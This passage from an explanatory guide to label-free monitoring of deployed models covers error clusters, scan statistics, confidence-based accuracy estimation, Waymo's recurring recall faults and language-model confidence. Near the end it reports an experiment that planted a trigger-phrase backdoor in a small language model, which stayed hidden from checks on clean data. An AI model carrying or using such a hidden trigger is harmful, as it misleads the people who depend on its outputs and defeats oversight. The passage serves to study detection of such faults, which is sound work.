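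Checking for contradictions can reveal some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", and ask about them separately. If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. In the models' text answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after the researchers corrected for a tendency to answer "yes". In the remaining cases, at least one model was consistently wrong, which the check can't distinguish from being consistently right. The insurer could ask whether a policy covers a claim and, separately, whether the policy excludes it.

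### Clusters that arise by chance

Independent errors are not spread evenly across segments. The table shows how often several errors fall in the same segment on the same day in a healthy system with 200 segments of 10 claims each and a 2% error rate.

| Errors in the segment | Chance for one particular segment | Average number of such segments a day | How often the insurer sees one |
|---|---|---|---|
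| 1 or more | 18% | 37 | Every day |
| 2 or more | 1.6% | 3.2 | Nearly every day |
| 3 or more | 0.086% | 0.17 | About every six days |
| 4 or more | 0.003% | 0.006 | About twice a year |

On a typical healthy day, about three segments have an error rate of at least 20%, ten times the normal rate. About once every six days, one has a rate of at least 30%. A manager who receives a list of the worst segments each morning will therefore nearly always see an alarming error rate at the top.

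How unusual an error count is depends on whether the insurer chose the segment before seeing the errors. If an office installs a new scanner on Monday and an analyst decides in advance to watch its claims on Tuesday, two errors would deserve attention, because that segment has two or more on only 1.6% of healthy days. But an analyst who searches all 200 segments and reports the worst one will find at least two errors on almost any healthy day.

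The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to account for searching many segments, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of segments. To keep the daily chance of any false alarm below 5%, the insurer divides 5% by its 200 segments and allows each a 0.025% chance. Three errors in a segment occur by chance more often than that, so the insurer raises an alert at four. The correction works whether or not the segments are independent.

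The higher threshold delays the detection of moderate faults. The broken scanner, with 10 errors out of 10, still triggers an alert on the first day. But a segment whose error rate has risen to 20% reaches four errors on only 12% of days, so the average wait is about eight days. Pooling a week's claims makes such a fault easier to detect. Each segment then has 70 claims and the corrected threshold is eight errors. A segment with a 20% error rate averages 14 errors a week and reaches the threshold in 98% of weeks. If a review takes only a few minutes, the insurer might prefer to investigate every segment with three errors in a day. It would then have a false alarm about every six days and detect the same fault in about three days.

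### Scan statistics

Segments have fixed edges, but a burst of errors can begin at any minute. Suppose the insurer's 40 errors arrive at random over an eight-hour day, an average of five an hour. The chance of 12 or more between 10 and 11 o'clock is about 0.5%. The chance that at least one of the eight clock hours has that many is about 4%. If an analyst slides a one-hour window along the day to find the highest count, the chance that it reaches 12 rises to roughly 15%, because the window can line up with a random cluster wherever it falls.

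The highest count in the sliding window is called a *scan statistic*. The insurer has to compare it with the highest counts on healthy days, not with the count in a typical hour. In this example, the threshold has to be 14 errors in an hour to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% a day.

Epidemiologists search for disease outbreaks in a similar way, with windows of different sizes on a map or calendar. Windows of different sizes need a common scale, and the likelihood ratio provides one. If a window contains c errors and a healthy system would average e, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for a raised error rate is:

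c × ln(c/e) − (c − e)

Three errors in one day score 5.3 in a segment that averages 0.2 a day. Eight errors in one week score 7.3 in a segment that averages 1.4 a week. A whole day with 52 errors scores only 1.6 when the daily average is 40. The scan keeps the highest score from all the windows.

The insurer can find the threshold by simulation. It generates several thousand healthy histories, runs the same search on each one and records the highest score. If the real score exceeds 95% of the simulated ones, the cluster is unusual even after allowing for the search. The simulated histories must include ordinary patterns such as busy Monday mornings, or the scan will keep flagging those patterns as unusual.

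### Finding weak segments automatically

Scans can only search the times and categories the insurer has recorded. If nobody records whether a car is electric, sorting by existing categories will not reveal the battery fault. Researchers have therefore developed *slice discovery*, which looks for groups of similar cases where a model performs badly. A typical method converts each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers, and then uses clustering to find groups with many errors. A person then examines each group and tries to name what its cases have in common.

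A useful group needs both a high error rate and a recognisable theme. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) points out that a random collection of misclassified images has a high error rate but is unlikely to be coherent. *Domino* (2022) requires each group to represent a concept familiar to an expert in the field, and counts a group as weak if performance is worse inside it than outside by some margin. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) compares the group with all cases, including the group itself. The difference matters for large groups. If half of all cases have an error rate of 6% and the other half 2%, the gap is four percentage points by *Domino*'s definition and two by the other.

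The search should use labelled cases that the model did not see in training. Deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so their few mistakes there reveal little about how they fail on new cases.

Automatic discovery makes the problem of chance clusters much worse because there are so many possible groups. Twenty yes-or-no features define 760 segments when combined two at a time and 9,120 when combined three at a time. The usual correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of groups tested, but that number is not obvious when a method can draw a boundary anywhere.

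A reviewer may also mislabel a group that an algorithm has found. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models often perform normally on the full set of cases that fit the label. For example, an algorithm might return 30 insurance claims, 12 of which the model got wrong, and a reviewer might notice that most involve hail. If the insurer checks all of its hail claims, the error rate could be the usual 2%, because the algorithm had gathered the hail claims that the model got wrong and left out most of those it got right.

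#### Why a found cluster needs fresh data

When analysts select a segment because its error count is high, they can't use the same count as independent confirmation of a fault. Suppose a healthy segment happens to have three errors in 10 claims. Its apparent error rate is 30%, but it will average 0.2 errors in the next 10 claims, like any other healthy segment, whereas a real fault would persist.

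The insurer should therefore treat a found cluster as a hypothesis, write down exactly which claims belong to it and collect new cases. Because the segment is defined before the new results come in, the test needs no correction for the search. A small audit is often enough. In 50 new claims, a healthy segment has five or more errors only 0.3% of the time, while a segment with a 20% error rate does 98% of the time. Five or more errors are thus about 300 times as probable with the fault as without it. An audit of random claims is much less informative, because few of them would come from the suspect segment.

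If the suspected fault is dangerous, it can cause harm while the insurer waits for fresh cases. The insurer can limit that harm by sending the segment's claims to clerks, whose reviews also produce labels.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has had two recurring faults with unusually detailed public records. In the first, cars in Austin and Atlanta passed school buses with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025 that reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

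The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out. All 3,067 recalled cars had received this software, so the errors had a common cause and clustered in time and in one kind of situation.

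Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and it reached all the cars between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo decided to issue a recall. It knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

An engineer could have chosen "stopped school buses" as a segment to watch before any car passed one, so a rise in errors there needs no correction for searching through many segments. The errors were also quick to label because Austin's school buses carry cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the school district reviewed its footage after the incident in Atlanta and found 20 cases since the first week of classes in August. If some happened before the new software was widely used, they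 may have had another cause.

It was harder to establish whether the fix worked. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter in which the district counted five violations after Waymo's assurance of 5 November that updates were in place. But the updates did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved the old software. Education Week (2026) put the district's total at 23 when the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened an investigation on 23 January. That is three more cases in about five school weeks, compared with the six or seven expected at the earlier pace. If the rate had not changed, a fall that large would still happen by chance about one time in ten. The fix had therefore not ended the problem, and it was unclear from these figures whether it had reduced the rate.

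One of the later cases had a different immediate cause. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. A monitor that counted only passed buses would have grouped this case with the cases caused by the software fault, but correcting the software's predictions could not have prevented this one.

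When Waymo announced the recall, it said that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. The comparison is relevant because five other vehicles passed the same bus on 12 January. Waymo also declined to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But regulators still doubted that the fix was adequate, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars. Most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said the fix was in place, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

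### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

In the second fault, cars drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. The events up to May in the table below come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn counts come from a later recall, which Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | Cars entering closures | Response |
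|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1, in Phoenix | None recorded before the next events |
| 19 April | 5, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | 7, in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving, then recalled 3,871 cars and updated their software in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Waymo released a further update on 6 November |
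| 9 November | 3, on US 101 near Burlingame | California restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November |

The 13 entries in spring fell on only three days and were probably not independent, since cars with the same software were likely to respond in the same way to the same signs and cones. In Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs for ramp closures. In the Bay Area, they drove between cones, either because they failed to recognise the construction zone or because they gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The number of closures matters more than the number of cars for estimating how often the software fails at a closure, but an estimate of the danger to road workers should include every car.

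Waymo handled the spring fix as a monitoring team would want. It restricted the affected driving, looked for the cause, updated the software and resumed freeway trips on 25 June, but similar errors returned in the autumn. Three more cars entered a closure three days after Waymo's next update, which was intended to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

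California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". It cited the repeated entries into construction zones after the corrective action in May, and a car that appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then halted freeway trips nationwide, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November, it filed a recall covering 4,488 cars. Waymo describes the circumstances as unusual and says that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries. It was still working on a permanent remedy at the end of the month.

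### A good average and a recurring fault

In November 2026, Fortune reported Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, in which its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The two faults are compatible with that figure because Waymo knew of no collisions from either the school-bus software fault or the closed-lane events, and the autumn freeway events happened after the analysis period.

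A fault that appears only in a rare situation could cause injuries and still barely change the average. Suppose that over some distance human drivers would have 100 injury crashes, 0.1 of them at road closures, and Waymo's cars have 18. If Waymo's cars became 20 times as dangerous as human drivers at closures, they would have about two crashes there. Their total would rise from 18 to about 20, and Waymo could still report 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

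The district's count of 23 passed buses in Austin shows that Waymo's cars repeated the error, but it doesn't give the error rate, because it leaves out the buses for which the cars stopped correctly. Comparing the cars with human drivers would require the number of stopped buses that each group encountered. Regulators can reasonably act without that comparison when the same error continues after a fix, because every car with the software may repeat it near children or road workers, and an injury rate would reveal the danger only after someone had been hurt.

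## Shifts in confidence scores

To find a cluster of errors, the insurer has to know or suspect which claims the system got wrong. Confidence scores are available sooner, because the system attaches one to every output as an estimate of how likely that output is to be right. The insurer can infer a drop in accuracy from a drop in the average score only by making several assumptions, and it can't check the most important one without labels.

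### Where the scores come from

A classifier first calculates a number called a logit for each possible answer. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = e^(zⱼ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

The system chooses the answer with the highest probability, and that probability usually serves as the confidence score. If "pay", "refuse" and "ask for more documents" have logits of 4, 1 and 0, the system chooses "pay" with 94% confidence.

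This calculation does not ensure that 94% of such outputs are right. Scores are *calibrated* if outputs given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Neural networks are often overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T. Engineers choose T so that average confidence matches accuracy on labelled data. With T = 2, the confidence in the example falls from 94% to 74%. "Pay" still has the highest probability, so the decision stays the same.

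Language models have three kinds of confidence score. The first uses the probability that the model calculates for each token, the small pieces of text that make up its answer. This works well enough for a one-word answer such as "refuse", but long answers have low probabilities just because they are long. Fifty tokens with a probability of 98% each have a joint probability of 36%. The probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer.

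Stated confidence is simpler to obtain. The user asks the model how confident it is, and the model outputs a figure such as "90%". This figure is generated text and may not match the token probabilities.

A third way to get a confidence score is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. If eight answers out of ten are "refuse", the score is 80%. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a score of 100%.

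### The argument from confidence to accuracy

Suppose a calibrated system gives 1,000 outputs 90% confidence and another 1,000 outputs 80%. About 1,700 of them should be right, or 85%, the same as the average confidence. The argument for monitoring confidence is that today's average confidence estimates today's accuracy if the scores were calibrated during the baseline period and the relation between inputs and correct answers has not changed since.

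The insurer can test the first premise by grouping labelled baseline claims by score and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If the two differ, recalibration can often correct the scores. The precision of this check depends on the number of labelled claims. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 500 claims contains 10 errors on average, but the measured rate could easily be 1% or 3%.

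To be useful for monitoring, confidence scores have to be calibrated and also lower, on average, for the claims that the insurer's system gets wrong. If the system gave every claim 98% confidence, its scores would be calibrated at baseline, but their average could never change.

The second premise fails under concept drift, which can make many outputs wrong without changing the scores at all.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion may not follow. Suppose the system gives 80% confidence to a group of claims, half for cars and half for roofs. It is right on 90% of the car claims and 70% of the roof claims, so the group as a whole is calibrated. After a storm, 90% of the claims in this group are for roofs. Accuracy then falls to 72% while confidence stays at 80%, even though the correct answer to each claim is the same as it would have been before the storm. Average confidence stays reliable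 only if the scores are calibrated separately for each kind of claim whose share might change.

### Four estimates from the same scores

Suppose the insurer's system has an average confidence of 0.92 at baseline and an accuracy of 98%, so it is underconfident. One day, its average confidence over 2,000 claims is 0.88. If the scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.10, their average has a standard deviation of about 0.0022, and the fall of 0.04 is about 18 times that. Even if the scores were as spread out as they could be with three possible answers, the fall would still be about seven standard deviations of the average, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

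Average confidence may fall because the claims have become harder. In the earlier example, the error rate was 1% for simple claims and 6% for complex ones, so the overall rate rose from 2% to 3% when complex claims grew from 20% to 40% of the total. If average confidence is 0.96 for simple claims and 0.76 for complex ones, the same change in the mix lowers the overall average from 0.92 to 0.88.

There are several ways to turn the new scores into an estimate of accuracy:

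| Method | Estimated accuracy | Estimate in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean of the new scores | 88% |
| Difference of confidences | Baseline accuracy − (baseline mean score − new mean score) | 98% − (92% − 88%) = 94% |
| Average thresholded confidence | Share of new scores at or above a threshold t | 96.5% |
| Confidence-based performance estimation | Mean of the new scores after recalibration | 97% |

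The difference of confidences corrects for the system's original underconfidence, but it assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as confidence.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced average thresholded confidence in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The method uses labelled baseline data to set a threshold so that the share of scores below it equals the error rate. The share of new scores below the same threshold is then the estimate of the new error rate. The insurer's baseline error rate is 2%, so the threshold is set where 2% of baseline scores fall below it. If 0.5% of simple claims and 8% of complex ones score below that threshold, the estimated error rate for the new mix is 3.5%.

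Confidence-based performance estimation is the main open-source method in industry, according to Solozobov, and comes from the monitoring tool NannyML. It first uses labelled data to convert each score into a calibrated probability that the output is right. In the example, calibration raises the average score to 99% for simple claims and 94% for complex claims, so the method correctly estimates 97% accuracy for the new mix.

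The calibrated probabilities can also be used to estimate other measures, such as recall, the share of claims the system should refuse that it does refuse. Suppose the system refuses 100 claims, with an average calibrated probability of 90% that refusal is correct. About 90 of those refusals should be right. If the average probability for the other 1,900 claims is 1%, the system missed about 19 that it should have refused. Its estimated recall is therefore 90 out of 109, or 83%.

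The correct estimate of 97% depends on the explanation being right. If a software update had only rescaled the scores, as temperature scaling does, average confidence could fall to 0.88 while accuracy stayed at 98%. All four methods would then show a decline that had not happened. If the rules for complex claims had changed as well, accuracy could be far below 97% with the same scores. Solozobov points out that confidence-based performance estimation relies on calibration and typically overestimates accuracy when concept drift damages that calibration.

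### MOVAL

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (October 2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues compared these methods with their own tool, MOVAL. When some answers are rare in the training data, applying the same adjustment to every answer can leave the system overconfident in common answers and underconfident in rare ones. MOVAL therefore fits a separate temperature, difference or threshold for each possible answer. Its recommended version averages the calibrated probabilities from three estimation methods.

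The researchers tested MOVAL on six image tasks. For two, they trained networks on everyday images after making some classes up to 100 times rarer than others, then applied 95 artificial distortions to the test images. For a third, they trained a network to classify skin lesions using one collection of images and tested it on seven collections from other institutions. The table shows how far, on average, each method's estimate was from the true accuracy, in percentage points. The methods in the first three rows use the highest softmax probability as the score and either leave it unadjusted or adjust it the same way for every class.

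| Method | Everyday images, 10 classes | Everyday images, 100 classes | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.6 | 46.7 | 20.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 11.7 | 9.0 | 15.3 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 4.1 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| MOVAL | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.9 |

Uncorrected average confidence was of little use, and the thresholded method was much better. MOVAL's advantage was clearest on the skin-lesion task, the only one of these tasks with real differences between institutions. However, Li and colleagues chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure. If they made those choices after comparing results, the comparison is biased towards MOVAL, because a team deploying MOVAL has to choose a combination before knowing the true accuracy.

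Estimates that are off by an average of three or four percentage points can still reveal a collapse in accuracy, but they are too imprecise for the insurer to detect a doubling of its error rate from 2% to 4%. The estimates might be closer under a milder change than those in the experiments, but the insurer would need evidence of that from its own claims.

Other measures were harder to estimate than accuracy. MOVAL's estimates of precision, the share of outputs assigned to a class that really belong to it, were off by an average of 24 points on the three tasks. Estimates of accuracy also had large errors when class frequencies changed a lot. When the test set contained only the two rarest of the ten classes of everyday images, the average error was 27.0 points, and adjusting for each class separately reduced it only to 21.7.

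MOVAL needs about 60 labelled examples per class for stable results. Li and colleagues designed it mainly for changes in how people acquire images, such as a new scanner. They assume that class definitions and the patient population stay the same, and that the adjustments learned at baseline still work on the new data. They recommend human review or more labels if the estimated performance is too low, if different kinds of confidence score disagree, or if the estimated class frequencies are far from the baseline.

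### Why no method works under every kind of drift

Better calibration can't remove the need for such assumptions. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the accuracy of every classifier under every kind of drift without labels for the new cases. Even complete knowledge of the labelled baseline data and the new inputs is enough only if it leaves one possible relation between the new inputs and their correct answers.

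A simplified version of their example shows why. Suppose a fraud filter refuses every claim with a warning sign, such as an altered invoice, and pays all the others. At baseline, 180 of every 1,000 claims have the sign, and half of those are fraudulent. Later, the number with the sign rises to 500. There are at least two possible explanations:

| Claims per 1,000 | Baseline | Later, if fraud has become more common | Later, if the sign is as reliable as before |
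|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent, with the sign | 90 | 450 | 250 |
| Honest, with the sign | 90 | 50 | 250 |
| Fraudulent, without the sign | 10 | 50 | 6 |
| Honest, without the sign | 810 | 450 | 494 |
| Errors | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 256 (26%) |

In the first explanation, a case of label shift, fraudulent and honest claims look the same as before but fraud is more frequent. In the second, a case of covariate shift, half of the claims with the sign are still honest. The filter's inputs, outputs and scores are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only those must give the same accuracy estimate for both. Average confidence, calibrated at baseline, gives an estimate of 74%, which is right for the second explanation and 16 points too low for the first.

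The insurer could settle the question by investigating a few refused claims. Out of 20, it would expect to find about 18 frauds if the first explanation is right and about 10 if the second is.

### Telegram and Reddit posts over time

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) shows how much a classifier's confidence can differ from its accuracy on real data. The researchers collected 30,066 messages posted between January and June 2026 by eleven Telegram channels that report on war. They ranked the messages by forwards per view, discarded the middle third, and used a simple classifier to predict from a message's text whether it was in the top or bottom third. They built a similar task from 36,642 Reddit posts about climate, using upvotes instead of forwards.

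The researchers trained each classifier on 4,000 examples (from January 2026 for Telegram and from 2019 for Reddit) and then applied it unchanged to later periods. For each period, they compared the true error rate with the mean uncertainty, which is 1 minus the average confidence. If the scores were calibrated, the two numbers would be equal.

| Telegram, 2026 | Mean uncertainty | True error | Reddit | Mean uncertainty | True error |
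|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.212 | 0.134 | 2019 | 0.241 | 0.153 |
| February | 0.232 | 0.240 | 2020 | 0.255 | 0.286 |
| March | 0.247 | 0.275 | 2021 | 0.263 | 0.318 |
| April | 0.242 | 0.309 | 2022 | 0.268 | 0.339 |
| May | 0.242 | 0.346 | 2023 | 0.268 | 0.345 |

Both classifiers were underconfident at first and overconfident later. On Telegram, the error rate rose from 0.275 in March to 0.346 in May, while uncertainty fell slightly but stayed near 0.24. Someone watching only the confidence scores would have thought performance had stopped declining. Estimating the May error rate from the difference of confidences would have given 0.164, less than half the true figure.

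Shakhovska and colleagues emphasise that their label-free monitor followed the rise in error, with rank correlations over five periods of 0.60 for Telegram and 0.90 for Reddit. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the periods in the same order. The main text describes a monitor that combines uncertainty with two other signals, but the supplementary table gives the same correlations for mean uncertainty alone. With so few periods, a correlation of at least 0.60 would occur by chance more than one time in six.

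The results for the first period may also be too favourable. The researchers used a technique called conformal prediction to turn the scores into sets of answers that should include the correct one in about 90% of new cases from the training period. For the Telegram classifier trained on 4,000 messages, the sets included the correct answer in 95% of January cases, and this share was lower for classifiers with less training data. That pattern would be surprising in messages the classifiers had never processed, and it suggests that some of the January test messages were also in the training data. This overlap would make both the error rate and the uncertainty too low for that month. Without January, the Telegram correlation falls to about 0.2, but the comparison between March and May doesn't depend on the January figures.

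The Telegram drift probably involved more than a change in the inputs. The researchers also measured how easily a second classifier could distinguish each month's messages from January's. Messages were easiest to distinguish in March, when uncertainty also peaked, and then became harder to distinguish while the error rate kept rising. Plausibly, readers' interests changed, so that the same kind of message attracted more or fewer forwards.

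The monitor was still useful for choosing which outputs to trust. When the system answered only the 70% of Telegram cases with the lowest estimated risk, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%. On Reddit, it fell from 32% to 27%. Scores can therefore help a team decide which cases to send to a person, even when the average score is a poor estimate of accuracy.

### When confidence rises or spreads out

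A team that looks only for falling confidence will miss some faults. Suppose the insurer's broken scanner drops the page that lists what each policy excludes. Nothing on the remaining page gives a reason to refuse payment, so the system pays every claim in that segment with 99% confidence. The average score rises even though many payments are wrong. Confidence can also rise because the claims have become easier or an update has rescaled the scores, so a rise needs as much investigation as a fall.

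Another experiment by Shakhovska and colleagues shows that damaged inputs can produce confident mistakes. They averaged the probabilities from two classifiers, one using the text of Reddit posts and the other using data about the author and community. When they corrupted the text data, the error rate rose from 23% to 45%. If the text classifier's probabilities had moved close to 50%, the other classifier would have decided nearly every case, and the error rate would have been about 29%. The text classifier must therefore often have given corrupted text a probability further from 50% than the other classifier's.

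Giving more weight to the more confident classifier also led to an error rate of 45%. With two classifiers and two possible answers, this weighting always leads to the same decision as a plain average, so the matching error rate adds no evidence that classifiers stay confident on damaged inputs, although the researchers present it as such.

The spread of the scores can change while the average stays the same. In this invented example, the average is 0.92 in both periods:

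| Confidence score | Average within the band | Share at baseline | Share later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | 0.70 | 10% | 15% |
| 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.93 | 70% | 47% |
| Above 0.98 | 0.995 | 20% | 38% |

The increase in very high scores hides a 50% increase in very low ones. This could happen if a batch of blurred documents arrived together with many routine claims, or if an update made the scores more extreme. Charting the share of claims in each score band would show the change.

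Financial firms often summarise such changes with the population stability index. For each band, they multiply the change in its share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, then add up the results. Here the index is 0.23. Solozobov reports that firms commonly treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, but that this threshold has no theoretical basis. The threshold also ignores the number of cases. Chance would often produce an index of 0.2 in a segment of 10 claims, but almost never with 2,000. The index does not show whether the change is harmful.

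### D3M

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui et al., 2025) presents D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), a monitor designed to raise an alert only when a change is harmful. The method relies on the fact that many different models can fit the same training data. These models tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data. If they disagree about new inputs, the training data did not determine the answer, and the deployed model is more likely to be wrong.

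D3M has three steps:

1. The team trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible logits for each case instead of a single set.
2. It takes a random sample of normal cases and draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers from those ranges. It records the highest share of cases on which any one set disagrees with the model's usual answers. Repeating this for 1,000 samples gives a baseline.
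3. During use, the team makes the same calculation for an equally large sample of new, unlabelled cases. It raises an alert if the result is higher than 90% of the baseline values, which should produce a false alarm for about 10% of normal samples.

D3M resembles monitoring average confidence because it produces the alternative answers by drawing at random from the model's own probabilities. At the standard setting, a case with 90% confidence gets a different answer in about 10% of draws. Disagreement therefore increases when confidence falls, so D3M is likely to miss changes that leave the model confidently wrong.

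The researchers tested D3M on three changes in data already known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease data from different hospitals, a newly collected set of everyday images, and tissue images from a different hospital. The table shows how often D3M detected each change.

| New cases in the sample | Heart disease | Everyday images | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 40% | 89% |
| 20 | 25% | 45% | 93% |
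| 50 | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| 200 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

D3M's results were erratic on small samples. With 50 heart-disease cases, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between training runs. An earlier method called Detectron detected more of the changes in the heart-disease data and everyday images with samples of 20 or 50, but it needs the original training data and further training during use. D3M needs neither, which helps hospitals that can't keep patient data on every device.

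Nguyen and colleagues also used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on older records performed about as well on patients from 2018 to 2021, and D3M raised few alerts. When the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the test data, performance dropped and D3M detected the change. These results are the best evidence that D3M can ignore some harmless changes and still detect harmful ones.

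The detection rates in the table are probably higher than a new user would achieve. The researchers chose settings that gave few false alarms and the highest detection rate on the changes they were testing, but a team can't tune a monitor to drift that hasn't happened yet. The researchers also repeated the training until ten runs had a false-alarm rate below 10% on normal data, and reported only those runs. This second choice is easier to reproduce, because a team could check its own false-alarm rate before using the monitor and retrain if necessary.

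Even at those detection rates, most alerts could be false. If D3M detects 93% of harmful changes and raises a false alarm for 10% of normal samples, an alert is about nine times as likely with a fault as without one. But if 2% of weeks contain a fault, as in the earlier example, only about 16% of alerts would indicate a real fault.

The mathematical guarantees also hold only if the rule linking inputs to correct answers stays the same, so they don't cover concept drift. Even without concept drift, the method can fail if the original model is poorly trained, because the alternative models may then disagree with it as much on normal data as on the new data. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this case D3M detects harmful changes about as rarely as it raises false alarms.

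### Confidence in language models

These results may not carry over to systems that generate text answers. Li and colleagues say MOVAL still needs broader testing, including on modern foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots.

Shakhovska and colleagues tested one language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the Telegram task. They trained it on January messages to choose between "often" and "rarely". Its accuracy fell from 70% to 59% over five months, and its scores became less reliable. The sets of answers built from those scores should have included the correct answer 90% of the time, but the share that did fell from 89% to 81%. These results come from a small model used as a classifier and may not hold for the stated confidence of a large chatbot.

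The same model can also have a planted fault while its scores look normal. The researchers added a rare phrase to 20% of the training messages in one class. When they added the phrase to messages from the other class, the model misclassified 99% of them, compared with 39% for a model without the planted fault. On ordinary messages, the answer sets still included the correct answer 88% to 90% of the time, so a check on clean data would not have revealed the problem. The researchers ran this test only once at each setting, but the difference is very large.

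Monitors can gauge a model's confidence in a written answer by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. If the model invents a date, it may well invent a different one next time. Semantic entropy, a method published in *Nature* in 2024, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread, so two wordings of the same answer don't count as a disagreement. It can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time. Asking a second model helps only partly, because different models often share errors.

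The insurer can test whether a language model's scores track its errors by labelling a sample of recent answers as right or wrong. At an error rate of 2%, a sample of 400 answers would contain about eight errors. If at least seven of the eight fell in the lower-scoring half of the sample, that would be reasonable evidence that low scores deserve attention, because it would happen only 3.5% of the time if scores and errors were unrelated. The insurer would need to repeat the test after each change of model or prompt, since either can alter both the scores and the errors.

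## Unexpected classifications and other odd outputs

The insurer can also monitor the outputs themselves, as well as the confidence scores. Suppose it uses a language model to write letters that explain its decisions. If an English letter contains a word in another script, which should almost never happen, an automatic check can catch it. If the classifier refuses twice as many claims as usual in a week, a comparison with the baseline can reveal the increase, even though each refusal looks ordinary. But if the letters begin to use a phrase that nobody at the insurer is counting, someone has to notice the phrase before anyone can measure how often it appears.

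### When one odd output is enough

Some outputs are impossible while a system is working correctly. If a classifier may only return "pay", "refuse" or "ask for more documents", a single "approve" proves that something has broken.

Such certainty is rarely possible with language models, because they pick each token at random according to calculated probabilities, and even very strange tokens have a small chance of being picked. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes brief bursts of seemingly random tokens in the reasoning its model writes before answering. The developers flag a token if it is rare in general and the model gave it less than about 14% of the probability it would have if all tokens were equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is less than 1 in 700,000. They find the rule a good indicator but too imprecise for correcting the model's training. The model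 usually continues reasoning as if the stray token were not there, whereas a corrupted memory or a numerical fault tends to do lasting damage.

Suppose a bizarre output occurs once in 10 million letters when the insurer's system is healthy, and a fault raises that to once in 1,000. An employee reads 100 letters at random and finds one case of it. The chance of finding exactly one is about 9% with the fault and 1 in 100,000 without it. The likelihood ratio is about 9,000, so even if the insurer had given this fault only a 1 in 1,000 chance beforehand, its probability rises to about 90%.

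If the employee instead searches a million letters and finds one, the conclusion is the opposite, because the fault would have produced about 1,000.

| Letters examined | Expected number with the fault | Expected number without it | Likelihood ratio if exactly one turns up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 9,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | 3,700 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | Practically zero |

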